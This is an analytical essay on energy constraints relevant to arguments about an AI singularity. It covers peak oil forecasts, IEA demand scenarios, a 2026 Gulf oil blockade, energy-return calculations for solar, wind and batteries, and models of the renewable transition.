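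Some writers on depletion also suggested that world oil output might never regain its level of November 2018. Total supply has since regained that level, around 100 million barrels a day, but it includes natural gas liquids and biofuels, and the claim usually referred to crude oil alone. Crude output fell after 2018 for reasons unrelated to geology, including the pandemic and deliberate cuts by exporting countries, so even several years below the old peak would be weak evidence of depletion.

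Forecasters have been most accurate about the output of a single kind of oil, and their worst errors came from assuming that nothing would replace it. The next replacement is harder to identify, and Delannoy and colleagues expect no other type of oil to grow as tight oil did. The Straits Times' *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026) reports that OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, thinks American tight oil probably peaked in 2025. It expects output from countries outside OPEC and its allies to peak from the early 2030s. The model by Nakaya and Matsushima predicts that world output will peak around 2041, but it uses data only up to 2012, before most of the growth in tight oil.

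### Will demand peak first?

Oil production could also peak because people want less oil. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* includes several scenarios for demand. In its Stated Policies Scenario, which includes measures governments have proposed but not yet adopted, demand levels off at about 103 mb/d by 2030, then slips to just over 101 mb/d in 2035 (Shafaq News, 2026, *IEA: Hormuz disruptions cut oil supply by 2.8bn barrels*). In a second scenario, governments respond to the year's oil crisis by electrifying faster, and demand falls to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%*).

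The Current Policies Scenario includes only rules already in force. Cars use less oil in this scenario too, but petrochemicals, aviation and heavy trucks need an extra 5 mb/d by 2035, which is more than cars save, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026).

Some critics think the IEA expects oil demand to peak too early. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* makes this case against the 2025 edition of the Outlook. Neil Atkinson, who used to head the IEA's oil division, and Adam Sieminski, who ran the US government's energy statistics agency, wrote it for a think tank that is sceptical of the energy transition. They argue that electric car sales are growing more slowly than the IEA assumed, that governments are weakening the policies that support them, and that developing countries will need more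 oil as they grow richer. OPEC, whose members earn much of their income from oil, goes further and expects demand of 124 million barrels a day in 2050.

The IEA's revisions support the critics. In 2024, all its scenarios showed oil demand levelling off or falling before 2030. Rigzone's *IEA Backs Bullish Oil Demand Growth Scenario in Tone Shift* reports that a year later the agency moved the peak in its Stated Policies Scenario to around 2030 and raised its figure for 2050 demand from 93.1 to 96.9 mb/d. It also brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in which demand reaches 113 mb/d in 2050.

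The evidence on electric cars is less favourable to the critics. Bousso (2025) reports in *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* that electric cars rose from 5% of new car sales worldwide in 2020 to 25% in 2025. He argues that the 113 mb/d scenario is too high because it holds the electric share at about 15% in countries such as the United States and India. The IEA says in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) that none of its scenarios is a forecast.

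If the critics are right, depletion becomes a bigger problem, because companies will need to find more oil. Atkinson and Sieminski estimate that under the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, companies would have to spend an extra $750 billion on exploration over ten years. Even with almost no growth in demand, they estimate that companies would need to spend an extra $300 billion. Anyone who expects demand to keep rising for a long time and oil to remain easy to supply has to explain where the additional fields will come from.

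### What happened when the Gulf's oil was cut off?

The Iran war of 2026 tested how the world copes with a sudden loss of oil. The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026) puts world supply in April at 95.1 million barrels a day (mb/d), down 12.8 mb/d, or 12%, since February. In August the strait still carried 7.6 mb/d, down from almost 21 mb/d before the war. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply, enough to supply the whole world for 27 days.

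Producers outside the Gulf raised output, Gulf exporters sent more oil by other routes, importers drew on their stocks, and people used less. The IEA's November figures allow a rough breakdown. The Gulf's losses up to then average 7.7 mb/d over the whole year. World supply was on course to fall by only 4.8 mb/d from 2025 to 2026, so extra production elsewhere made up about 3 mb/d, some of which would have come without a war. Demand was on course to fall by 2.7 mb/d. Stocks covered the remaining 2.1 mb/d, as the world went from adding 1.3 mb/d to storage in 2025 to withdrawing 0.8 mb/d in 2026.

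Oil demand had its largest year-on-year fall in May, when it was down by 5.8 mb/d, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast* (2026). Petrochemical plants and airlines cut back most at first. The IEA expects demand to recover by 2 mb/d in 2027, with petrochemicals accounting for almost 80% of the increase. It expects only a modest recovery in road fuels, because high prices have pushed drivers towards electric and more efficient vehicles.

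Diesel rose above $200 a barrel, or about $1.26 a litre. The Gulf exports diesel as well as crude, and its exports of refined products were still about half their pre-war level in November. World spending on imported oil and gas was on course to reach $1.6 trillion in 2026, 25% more than in 2025. Developing countries in Asia and Africa suffered most. More than four billion people live in countries that depend on the strait for over 30% of their oil.

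The direct effect on world output was probably small. A 2.6% drop in oil use lowers total energy use by a little under 1%. Mainstream and biophysical economists disagree about how much a 1% loss of energy reduces output, with estimates ranging from 0.07% to 0.5%. On that range, world output falls by between 0.06% and 0.4%. Higher prices do further damage by adding $320 billion to import bills, roughly 0.3% of world output, although exporters receive that money and spend part of it. Effects of this size could slow world economic growth, which is normally about 3% a year, but would not stop it by themselves. These figures are estimates of scale and do not measure actual growth in 2026.

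Oil statistics cannot show whether companies invested less in AI. The IEA does not seem to expect a lasting cut in that investment, since it still lists data centres among the strongest drivers of electricity demand in the Outlook it prepared during the crisis.

### How does a blockade differ from depletion?

A blockade removes oil much faster than depletion does. In GlobalShift's projection, the energy in world oil output falls by 1.6% a year after its peak. At that rate, losing the 12% that disappeared in two months in 2026 would take about eight years. In that time, many drivers would replace their cars anyway and could choose electric ones.

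In other ways a blockade is easier to survive than depletion. The Gulf's oil stayed in the ground, and by October world supply had recovered to 105.4 mb/d. Importers could run down their stocks because they expected the strait to reopen, but no stockpile could offset a decline lasting decades. Producers elsewhere could pump more, whereas under depletion many of their fields would be declining too. A blockade also leaves the energy return on the remaining oil roughly unchanged, while depletion tends to lower it.

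The crisis is evidence against the idea that the global economy is so tightly connected that it would collapse within months of losing a tenth of its oil. We can infer much less from it about whether an economy could keep investing through 30 years of decline.

So far, governments and companies have responded by planning new investment. Shafaq News reports that 25 countries have announced new electrification policies since February, and that parts of Asia and Africa are importing more solar panels and batteries. Companies are building or considering pipelines that could carry another 7 million barrels a day around the strait. These would cost about $40 billion and add around $2 to the price of each barrel exported. This response fits Denkenberger's view, that shortages attract investment, better than Biteau's, that they restrict it, although many of these projects are still plans.

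An oil shortage would affect AI mostly through the wider economy. Road transport uses about 45% of the world's oil, while oil-fired power stations supply only about 3% of the world's electricity. Data centres use diesel mainly in backup generators. Expensive diesel would raise the cost of mining copper, moving freight and building power plants, but it would not shut down running computers. A loss of natural gas would affect them more directly, because gas-fired stations generate more than a fifth of the world's electricity. The Gulf had lost 60 billion cubic metres of gas supply by November, about 1.4% of annual world production.

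## Do solar, wind and batteries return enough energy?

According to premise 4 of the argument against a singularity, renewables and storage cannot replace fossil fuels well enough or soon enough. Whether they can do it well enough depends partly on their energy return (EROI). A gas-fired power station burns fuel throughout its life, but a solar panel or wind turbine takes nearly all its energy before it starts work, when companies mine the materials, make the parts and install them. Researchers therefore often report the energy payback time, which is how long the device needs to generate as much energy as went into it. The return follows from it:

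EROI = lifetime ÷ energy payback time.

A panel that takes one year to generate the energy invested in it has a return of 30 if it lasts 30 years, but only 20 if it lasts 20. Panels also lose output as they age. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) assumes a loss of 0.7% a year, so over 30 years a panel averages about 90% of its original output. If the one-year figure is based on a new panel's output, ageing lowers the 30-year return from 30 to 27.

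### How long is the payback time?

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) estimates that a solar power system takes about one year, depending on location, to generate the energy it took to produce, and lasts about 20 years. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) estimates that this takes 1.2 years for silicon panels on a European rooftop and 0.9 years for thin cadmium telluride panels. The studies that Aramendia and colleagues draw on imply 0.7 to 3.1 years for solar and 0.9 to 1.9 years for wind turbines.

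Some of this range comes from differences in sunshine, because a panel that receives twice as much light takes half as long to generate the energy used to make it. According to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025), European-made systems take 1.1 years to do this in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south.

A panel's energy payback time also depends on the grid that supplies the factory, because purifying silicon takes a lot of electricity and an inefficient grid burns more fuel to provide it. Fraunhofer ISE estimates that making panels in Europe instead of China typically shortens the payback time by 9.5%.

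Better panels have made the biggest difference over time. Manufacturers used about 16 grams of silicon per watt of capacity in 2004 and 2 grams in 2024. Commercial panels now convert just under 25% of sunlight into electricity, up from about 17% ten years ago. Published payback times may lag behind these improvements. The International Energy Agency's solar programme did not release its largest update of public manufacturing data in over ten years until 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Updates PV Life Cycle Data for Sustainability*.

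The return also depends on whether analysts treat electricity as equal to fuel. Suppose making a panel takes 2,860 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of fuel, and the panel generates 1,000 kWh of electricity a year for 30 years. Most payback studies use the substitution method, which counts electricity as the fuel the grid would need to generate it. On a grid with an efficiency of 35%, the panel's yearly output counts as 2,860 kWh of fuel, so the payback time is one year and the return is 30. If electricity and fuel count equally, the return is 30,000 kWh divided by 2,860 kWh, or about 10.5.

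The higher figure is right for a country that uses solar power to shut down coal plants. It is also right if the factory runs entirely on electricity, since 2,860 kWh of fuel would have provided only 1,000 kWh of electricity. The lower figure is better for a factory that needs the fuel for heat. The same panel can therefore have a reported return of 30 or 10.

### Why do some studies find that solar power loses energy?

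In 2016 Ferruccio Ferroni and Robert Hopkirk calculated that solar power in Switzerland returns only 0.8 units of energy for each unit invested, a net loss. Raugei, Sgouridis and colleagues (2017), in *Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems*, recalculated the return item by item. The table gives kilowatt-hours of electricity per square metre of panel over 25 years. Both teams converted fuel inputs into the electricity the fuel could have generated at 38% efficiency.

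| | Ferroni and Hopkirk | Raugei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 2,203 | 2,827 |
| Energy to make the system | 1,300 | 290 |
| Replacing faulty equipment | 90 | 3–20 |
| Storage | 349 | Not counted |
| Labour and capital | 925 | 54–100 |
| EROI, first two inputs only | 1.6 | 9.1–9.7 |
| EROI, all inputs counted | 0.8 | 6.9–8.1 |

The largest disagreement is over data on the energy needed to make the system. Most of Ferroni and Hopkirk's sources were 6 to 18 years old. One source assumed silicon wafers 350 micrometres thick, with another 300 micrometres lost as the saw cut each slice. By 2013 manufacturers needed less than half as much silicon per watt. Correcting this input alone raises Ferroni and Hopkirk's return from 0.8 to 1.3, which turns the energy loss into a small gain.

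The dispute over labour and capital is about both what to count and which data to use. Ferroni and Hopkirk multiplied spending on wages and finance by the energy used per franc. Raugei and colleagues object that this counts some energy twice, because part of the spending pays for materials and factory energy already included in the first row. Ferroni and Hopkirk also assumed that a system cost 6,000 francs per kilowatt, when Swiss homeowners were paying about 2,800. Counting some energy for services is reasonable if analysts want to know how much energy society uses to get solar power, but then they have to count it for nuclear power and coal as well.

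Ferroni and Hopkirk have a point only about storage. They assumed that a quarter of the output would have to go through storage. Raugei and colleagues left storage out because nobody had built any for Swiss solar panels, and because Swiss hydroelectric dams can cover many of the gaps. Leaving it out is right for someone deciding whether to add one more panel to today's grid, but it does not answer whether a society can run mostly on solar power. Even so, adding the full 349 kWh to the second column gives a return of about 4, well above break-even. Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk (2017) stood by the original conclusion in *Further considerations to: Energy Return on Energy Invested*.

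Daniel Weissbach and colleagues published another influential set of low figures in 2013. They put the energy return on German solar power at 3.9, or 1.6 with storage, and the return on wind at 16, or 3.9 with storage. They used data on older panels and did not scale up the electricity to the fuel it replaces, which alone can make the return look about three times lower. They also assumed enough storage to cover long periods without sun or wind, so most of it would stand idle most of the time.

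### What return does renewable electricity need?

Renewable electricity can match fossil fuels with a lower return, because electric machines waste less energy. Aramendia and colleagues calculated how low that return can be, starting from their useful-stage return of 3.5 for fossil fuels. About 0.4 of the 3.5 units replace the energy invested, leaving 3.1. The figures imply that about 86% of electricity becomes useful energy. An electricity source with a return of *R* therefore leaves 0.86 × (*R* − 1) units, which matches the 3.1 from fossil fuels when *R* is 4.6.

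The return needed varies with the fuel and the use.

| What renewable electricity replaces | Return needed |
|---|---|
| Average mix of fossil fuels | 4.6 |
| Oil products | 3.1 |
| Coal | 9.0 |
| Natural gas | 10.6 |
| Fossil fuels in road transport | 2.4 |
| Fossil fuels in low-temperature heating | 14.3 |

In the studies that Aramendia and colleagues used, the median return is 11.4 for solar and 23.6 for wind, counting a unit of electricity as equal to a unit of fuel. Wind exceeds the return needed in every case in the table. Solar easily exceeds the return needed to match oil and narrowly exceeds that for gas, but it falls short of fossil fuels in low-temperature heating because boilers waste very little energy. Heat pumps mostly solve that problem. By the same formula, a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity lowers the return needed for heating from 14.3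 to about 5.4.

Studies of solar and wind may miss some energy inputs because researchers can't trace every supplier. Aramendia and colleagues cite work in which a fuller method raised the estimate of energy used by 13–33%. A 33% increase would lower the median return on solar from 11.4 to 8.6, which is still well above 4.6 but below the levels needed to match coal and gas. The fossil fuel figures are also too favourable, since they leave out equipment.

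Writers on depletion also expect mining to take more energy as companies use up the best ores. Aramendia examined this effect in a doctoral thesis and found that it would reduce the energy returns on renewables only marginally.

### What do Hagens and Ahmed disagree about?

David Murphy, Marco Raugei and two co-authors found higher energy returns for solar, wind and batteries than for oil. Nate Hagens attacked their paper in a video, and Ahmed defended it. The petroleum geologist Art Berman sided with Hagens.

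They disagree mainly about refineries. Hagens argues that a refinery mostly burns part of its own oil, so this energy should not count as an input from society. Berman therefore cut the refining input by two-thirds and got a return of 18 for oil. Ahmed replies that society cannot use the energy either way. Both descriptions are accurate, and they lead to two established formulas for EROI that imply the same surplus.

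The choice hardly matters for transport, which uses most oil, because solar power would move cars further per unit of energy invested even if Hagens is right about refineries. If oil returns 18 units of fuel for each unit of energy invested and a petrol car turns 20% of that fuel into motion, the driver gets 3.6 units of motion. If solar power returns 11.4 units of electricity and an electric car turns 77% of that into motion, the driver gets 8.8.

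Hagens also doubts that the return on renewables will keep improving, because wind turbines became about 30% more expensive when oil prices rose. Ahmed answers that solar power has become 99% cheaper since 1975, so the energy needed to make a panel must have fallen too. Neither price is a good measure of the energy used. According to Fraunhofer ISE, each doubling of cumulative production cut the price of solar panels by 25.7% but their energy payback time by only 12.8%. At those rates, ten doublings would cut the price by 95% and the payback time by 75%. Ahmed is right that the energy needed has fallen, but much of the fall in price comes from cheaper labour, bigger factories and thinner profit margins.

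A study led by Kevin Pahud, which Ahmed cites, provides more direct evidence. Between 1990 and 2015, the energy return rose from 12 to 23 for wind and from about 1 to 9 for solar. An analyst relying on solar data from the 1990s would have had good reason to be pessimistic.

### How much energy does it take to make a battery?

Biteau cites an estimate that making a battery takes 100 times as much energy as it can hold. That ratio counts only a single charge. A battery that holds 1 unit of energy and lasts for 5,000 cycles delivers 5,000 units, before charging losses. The 100 units used to make it are 2% of that.

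Biteau's figure of 100 is, if anything, too low. Jens Peters and colleagues reviewed studies of lithium-ion batteries in 2017 and found that making them took an average of 328 units of primary energy per unit of capacity. Qiang Dai and colleagues arrived at just over 300 for car batteries in 2019. A 35% efficient power station would turn 328 units of fuel into 115 units of electricity, so Biteau's figure is about right if it refers to electricity. At 328 units, making a battery takes 7% of the energy it delivers over 5,000 cycles. Charging and discharging lose roughly another 10%.

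Charles Barnhart and Sally Benson proposed a measure for this in 2013. Energy stored on energy invested (ESOI) is the electricity a storage device delivers over its life divided by the energy used to make it:

ESOI = cycles × depth of discharge × efficiency ÷ energy to make one unit of capacity.

For lithium-ion batteries, they assumed about 6,000 cycles, each using 80% of the capacity, with 90% efficiency and roughly 450 units of energy to make each unit of capacity. The result is about 10, or 13 with Peters's figure of 328 instead of 450. The result for lead-acid batteries is only about 2, because they wear out quickly. For pumped hydro, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, it is about 210, because a dam lasts for many decades and is mostly rock, earth and concrete.

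All these figures assume frequent use. A rarely used battery takes just as much energy to make but delivers far less. The table shows this for a battery that lasts 20 years or 5,000 cycles, whichever comes first, and ignores charging losses.

| How often the battery is used | Cycles | Energy to make it, as a share of energy delivered (Biteau's 100) | Same, with 328 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 5,000 | 2% | 7% |
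| Once a week | 1,040 | 10% | 32% |
| Once a month | 240 | 42% | 137% |
| Once a year | 20 | 500% | 1,640% |

Batteries are therefore good for moving solar power from noon to evening, but poor for covering the windless weeks that come a few times a year and hopeless for storing summer solar power until winter.

### How far does the return of the whole system fall?

The return of a power system depends on the energy used to make all its parts. Lloyd-Hurwitz, Khandoker and Reedman (2025), in *A system-wide Energy Return on Investment (EROI) approach to Australia’s renewables transition*, calculate it as

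system EROI = electricity delivered ÷ (sum of generation ÷ EROI + sum of storage ÷ ESOI).

The first sum covers each type of power plant, and the second covers each type of storage. The formula comes from *Systemwide energy return on investment in a sustainable transition* (Sahin, Solomon and colleagues, 2024).

In the most demanding scenario that Aramendia and colleagues tested, which is for the United States, a quarter of solar and wind power goes through storage, and grid operators discard another 14% because nobody can use it at the time. The next table applies the formula to those shares, starting from the median returns of 11.4 and 23.6 and assuming batteries with an ESOI of 10 and an efficiency of 90%. It then subtracts 4.5% for grid losses, the figure that Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues use for Australia.

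| | Solar | Wind | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 11.4 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
| With a quarter of output stored | 8.8 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| With 14% discarded as well | 7.6 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| With grid losses as well | 7.2 | 12.3 | 9.1 |

Solar generation has an energy return of 11.4, so generating 100 units takes 8.8 units of input. Batteries add 2.25 units of input, for a total of about 11. They take in 25 of the 100 units and deliver 22.5, losing 2.5. Grid operators discard another 14 units, which leaves 83.5, or 79.7 after grid losses. The return is 79.7 ÷ 11, or 7.2. The calculation leaves out the energy for building new power lines. One extra unit of input for them would lower the return to 6.6.

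These returns are all above 4.6, so the system would still deliver more useful energy than the average mix of fossil fuels. Including storage lowers solar's return below that of coal and gas, but wind's return remains higher than theirs. Aramendia and colleagues found similar results across eight scenarios for Europe, France, Britain and the United States.

Sahin and colleagues modelled the world's power supply to 2050 in nine scenarios, and the system's energy return stayed above about 10 in all of them. The return fell as the share of renewables grew and the system needed more storage and other supporting equipment, then levelled off once renewables supplied all the electricity. It fell more quickly in faster transitions.

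Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues found that the energy return in Australia stays near 10 as renewables replace coal, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15. They combined published returns for each technology with the grid operator's plans. They excluded some studies with very low returns, such as those below 1, which raises the average slightly. A second method, which counted energy lost in transmission but not the energy used to make equipment, gave large solar farms a return of 2.5. That result is hard to believe, because the method used the losses on an extra unit of power, which are higher than average losses.

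Both models cover only the power sector and use the same formula, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. They do show that a renewable grid can include storage without its energy return falling close to 1.

### What do seasonal gaps do to the result?

In northern Europe, solar panels generate several times less electricity in December, when people need the most heat, than in June. Suppose 10% of a year's electricity has to come from energy stored months earlier and the rest comes from the half-solar, half-wind system with a return of 9.1.

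If lithium-ion batteries stored that 10%, they would charge and discharge once a year. Making them would take 16.4 units of energy for every unit they delivered. The energy return of the whole system would fall to about 0.6, meaning the grid would use more energy than it supplied.

By contrast, storing surplus electricity as hydrogen would lower the system's return only from 9.1 to about 8.5, before counting the energy for the hydrogen equipment. Operators could use the surplus to split water, keep the hydrogen in underground caverns and burn it in winter. They would get back only about 35% of the electricity, so delivering 10 units would take about 29, but generating the extra units takes less than 2 units of input. The return would fall even less because some of the surplus is electricity the grid would otherwise discard.

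Ahmed prefers to build more solar and wind farms than the grid needs for most of the year. He cites a study by the Finnish company Wärtsilä in which a grid with capacity of four times peak demand needs only 4 to 10 days of storage and no seasonal storage. Solar and wind farms run well below full power most of the time, which limits the waste from overbuilding. If they average 25% of their capacity and average demand is 60% of the peak, the grid discards about 40% of their output, and the energy return on an even mix of solar and wind falls from 15.4 to 9.2.

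The remaining days of storage lower the return more if lithium-ion batteries provide them. Four days of storage, replaced every 20 years, would lower the system's return from 9.2 to about 3.5, and ten days would lower it to 1.8. Other studies that Ahmed cites estimate that only 36 to 90 hours are needed. With 36 hours, the return would be about 5.7, enough to match the average mix of fossil fuels, but with 90 hours it would be 3.6, which is too low. These figures put batteries at a disadvantage because they count all the fuel burned to power the battery factories, but they show that overbuilding is not enough if batteries have to cover long gaps.

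A renewable grid in a cold, dark country therefore needs something other than lithium-ion batteries to cover long gaps in supply, such as hydroelectric dams, hydrogen, cables to sunnier regions, or gas-fired power stations that run for a few weeks a year. Seasonal gaps are much smaller near the equator, and factories that use a lot of energy can move there more easily than cities can.

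## Can fossil fuels be replaced fast enough?

Solar and wind return enough energy to replace fossil fuels in most uses, but they need nearly all their energy input before they generate anything. If fossil fuels were already running down, the energy to build the replacements would have to come from a shrinking supply. Premise 4 is therefore also a claim about how fast fossil fuels can be replaced.

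### What is the energy trap?

In *The Energy Trap* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy argues that replacing fossil fuels can at first make an energy shortage worse. Suppose a country uses 100 units of fossil energy a year and its supply falls by 2 units each year. It fills the gap with a source that lasts 40 years and produces ten times the energy used to build it. The source needs four years to produce as much energy as its construction used, so adding 2 units of annual output takes 8 units in advance. That leaves the country 92 units for everything else in the first year, whereas if it built nothing, it would still have 98 in the second.

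If the country instead takes ten years to reach a building rate of 4 units a year, the energy left for other uses falls to about 86 units in years 8 and 9 and returns to 90 in year 12. Abandoning the programme would immediately free the energy used in construction for other purposes, so Murphy doubts that voters would support the programme for long enough.

A reply with the same title, *The Energy Trap* (2016), on the blog Bountiful Energy, argues that investors would make the decision, and that soaring energy prices would make building very profitable. It simulates a world in which the output of all fossil fuels peaks on the same day and halves in about 35 years, and nobody builds solar panels for the first seven years. Energy for other uses drops by 6% at worst and recovers to within 1% of its original level ten years later. With milder assumptions, the drop is less than 0.4%. The losses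 are smaller than Murphy's mainly because fossil output declines slowly at first, and because the builders use only 5% of the original energy supply each year for most of the simulation, compared with up to 16% in Murphy's example.

Both calculations assume payback times of three or four years, but recent estimates for solar power put the figure at one year. With a one-year payback time, the energy left for other uses in Murphy's ten-year build-up would fall by at most 6%. If the new equipment took no energy to make, the energy left for other uses would still fall by 4% before construction caught up with the decline. The industry's slow expansion therefore accounts for most of the 6% loss, and the energy used to build the equipment accounts for only a third.

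### How much energy does a growing fleet need?

Suppose the world's solar panels generate *E* units of energy a year. To grow at a rate *g*, the industry must add panels that generate *gE* units a year. If panels last *L* years, it must also replace about *E*/*L* units of annual output. Building each unit of annual output takes *T* units of energy, where *T* is the payback time in years. The share of the fleet's output needed to build more of it is therefore

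(*g* + 1/*L*) × *T*.

With a payback time of one year, a lifetime of 30 years and growth of 25% a year, this share is (0.25 + 0.033) × 1, or about 28%. The table also gives the share for a payback time of 2.6 years, which is the 30-year lifetime divided by 11.4, the median published energy return on solar. In that median, a unit of fuel counts the same as a unit of electricity.

| Growth per year | Share needed, payback in 1 year | Share needed, payback in 2.6 years |
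|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 13% | 35% |
| 25% | 28% | 74% |
| 50% | 53% | 139% |

The fleet yields no surplus when *g* reaches 1/*T* − 1/*L*, or roughly 1/*T*. That is growth of 97% a year with the shorter payback time and 35% with the longer one. The formula slightly overstates the energy that fast growth requires, because the panels wearing out today were built when the fleet was much smaller. At 25% growth with the shorter payback time, the exact share is 25% instead of 28%.

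A small fleet can grow faster than this limit if other energy sources support it. Solar panels added about 600 TWh to the world's annual electricity supply in 2025. Making that many panels takes roughly 1,600 TWh of energy, which is about 1% of what the world uses and comes mostly from fuel. Construction takes a noticeable share of society's energy only when the industry is large, and by then its percentage growth is likely to be lower. If the world replaced its entire energy supply evenly over 25 years, it would add 4% of the final fleet each year. Construction would take 4% of the energy supply with the shorter payback time and about 10% with the longer one.

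*Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) points out that a growing system needs energy for expansion as well as replacement, so technologies with low returns make a fast transition especially hard. In the formula, halving the energy return doubles the payback time *T*, which doubles the energy needed for both. Storage and grid losses also lengthen the payback time. An even mix of solar and wind with batteries has a system return of about 9, which gives a payback time of a little over three years if the equipment lasts 30.

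### Why do models of the transition disagree?

Several groups have applied this reasoning to the whole world. In *A Net Energy-based Analysis for a Climate-constrained Sustainable Energy Transition* (2015) and *The Sower's Way* (2016), Sgouridis, Bardi and Csala started from the net energy that people need and worked out how fast companies would have to build replacements for fossil fuels. In *Implications of net energy-return-on-investment for a low-carbon energy transition* (2018), King and van den Bergh took a published scenario for limiting global warming to 2°C and subtracted the energy industry's own energy use. In *Energy requirements and carbon emissions for a low-carbon energy transition* (2022), Slameršak, Kallis and O'Neill did the same for 14 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C.

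Two other models cover the economy in more detail. In *The Energy-emissions Trap* (2018), Sers and Victor calculated how much economic activity the energy sector would take up. MEDEAS, a model by Iñigo Capellán-Pérez and others, includes limits on minerals and land as well as damage from climate change.

| | Energy returns assumed | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sgouridis and colleagues | Renewables start at 20, with tests from 6.7 to 60 | Fossil fuels end by 2075 in the main example | No dip, because the model fixes net energy in advance |
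| King and van den Bergh | Solar 25 or 4, wind 18 or 5 | 2°C scenario to 2050 | Net energy per person 24–31% lower by 2050 |
| Slameršak and colleagues | Low, middle and high published values; renewables improve | 1.5°C scenarios to 2100 | Net energy per person falls by 10–34%, in some scenarios within a decade |
| Sers and Victor | Renewables may return less as their share grows | Fast enough to stay within a carbon budget | Growth slows, or reverses in the worst cases |
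| MEDEAS (2019 study) | Whole system falls from 12 to 3, then recovers to 5 | All electricity renewable by 2060 | Much less net energy from the same gross supply |

Most of the fall in net energy per person that King and van den Bergh report comes from the scenario they started with. In that scenario, gross energy supply rises by only 4% while world population grows by about a third, so gross supply per person falls by 22% whatever the energy returns are. The share of energy left after the energy industry's own use also drops, from 94.0% to 91.5% with high returns and from 93.3% to 82.9% with low ones. This alone would lower net energy by 3% or 11%.

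Part of that 22% is the usual accounting effect of replacing coal with solar and wind power. Power stations burned 95 EJ of coal in 2014 and, at 37% efficiency, produced about 35 EJ of electricity. Supplying that electricity from solar and wind farms lowers King and van den Bergh's gross total by 60 EJ, or 11%.

Slameršak and colleagues attribute the fall in net energy in their scenarios to more efficient energy use, not to a limit on supply. The largest declines, of 28% to 34% between 2015 and 2030, occur in scenarios that combine rapid decarbonisation with lower demand. The world did not follow those scenarios, and its energy use per person rose by 4% between 2015 and 2025. In two slower scenarios, net energy per person falls by 10% between 2030 and 2040, then starts to grow again after 2050.

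The MEDEAS result is more worrying because the low energy return causes the loss. If the return fell from 12 to 3, the same gross supply would provide 27% less net energy. If the return then recovered to 5, the supply would still provide 13% less than at 12. *A key feedback loop* (Daehn, Allanore and Olivetti, 2024) describes another study by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues in which energy scarcity and climate damage cause a persistent recession. Denkenberger, who reviewed Biteau's posts, thinks MEDEAS is too pessimistic about land use, climate damage and the growth of renewables.

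The assumed returns explain much of the gap between MEDEAS and the more optimistic models. Sahin and colleagues also included storage, but the return in their scenarios stayed above about 10, and a fall from 12 to 10 would lower net energy by only 2%. Norway and Cavalié warn that the choice of formula alone can change a system's return by a factor of two or more. Sers and Victor's result also depends on the assumed returns. Sers writes in *Against all odds?* that the energy sector takes a much larger share of the economy even with optimistic returns, but that growth may reverse if returns fall as renewables spread.

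Better models would also include the economy's reaction to a loss of net energy. Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way for improved integrated assessment*, point out that most transition models omit this. If less net energy means less investment, the industry builds more slowly and the shortage lasts longer, as Biteau fears. King and van den Bergh, and Slameršak and colleagues, calculated how much energy existing scenarios would require, so their results don't include this effect.

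In most of these models, climate targets make fossil fuels decline much faster than depletion alone would require. Sers and Victor's trap is a choice between exceeding the carbon budget and running short of energy. A society that exceeded the budget would suffer more climate damage but would still have the fuel. When King and van den Bergh instead extended past trends, net energy per person kept growing until 2050. This work is therefore better evidence of a conflict between energy use and climate targets than of an unavoidable energy descent.

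### How fast is the world building?

The IEA reports that the world added a record 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, three-quarters of it solar. It also added almost 110 GW of batteries, 40% more than the year before and more than the gas-fired capacity added in any single year. Solar power met over a quarter of the growth in world energy demand, the largest share of any source. Low-emission sources together, including nuclear power, met nearly 60%.

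Fossil fuel use still grew in 2025, but more slowly than in 2024. Oil demand rose by 0.7%, gas by about 1% and coal by 0.4%. The IEA estimates that solar panels, wind turbines, reactors, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided more than 35 EJ of fossil fuel use in 2025, or around 7%. With the same growth in demand, low-emission sources would have had to expand by about two-thirds more than they did to stop fossil fuel use from rising. Somewhat less might have been enough, since a unit of solar power can replace more than one unit of energy from coal.

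Replacement has gone furthest in electricity. Output from renewables and nuclear power grew by more than total electricity supply in 2025, so fossil fuel generation fell slightly. In *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, the IEA expects demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and renewables to overtake coal as a source of electricity. Gas-fired output is likely to stay flat. Coal-fired output is rising, partly because the Gulf crisis made gas expensive, and the IEA expects emissions from power stations to rise by 1%.

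At this pace the world could already offset much of the decline that Murphy feared. Fossil fuel use is about 500 EJ a year, so a 2% decline would remove 10 EJ. Power stations with 40% efficiency would turn that fuel into 4 EJ of electricity, or about 1,100 TWh. Low-emission generation grew by more than 860 TWh in 2025, over three-quarters of that amount. In 2011 Murphy had estimated that the solar capacity added the previous year was 6% of what the world needed, and the wind capacity 14%. However, nearly all of the growth in 2025 met new demand. If fossil fuel use had fallen by 2% while demand kept rising, the world would have needed more than twice as much new generation as it added.

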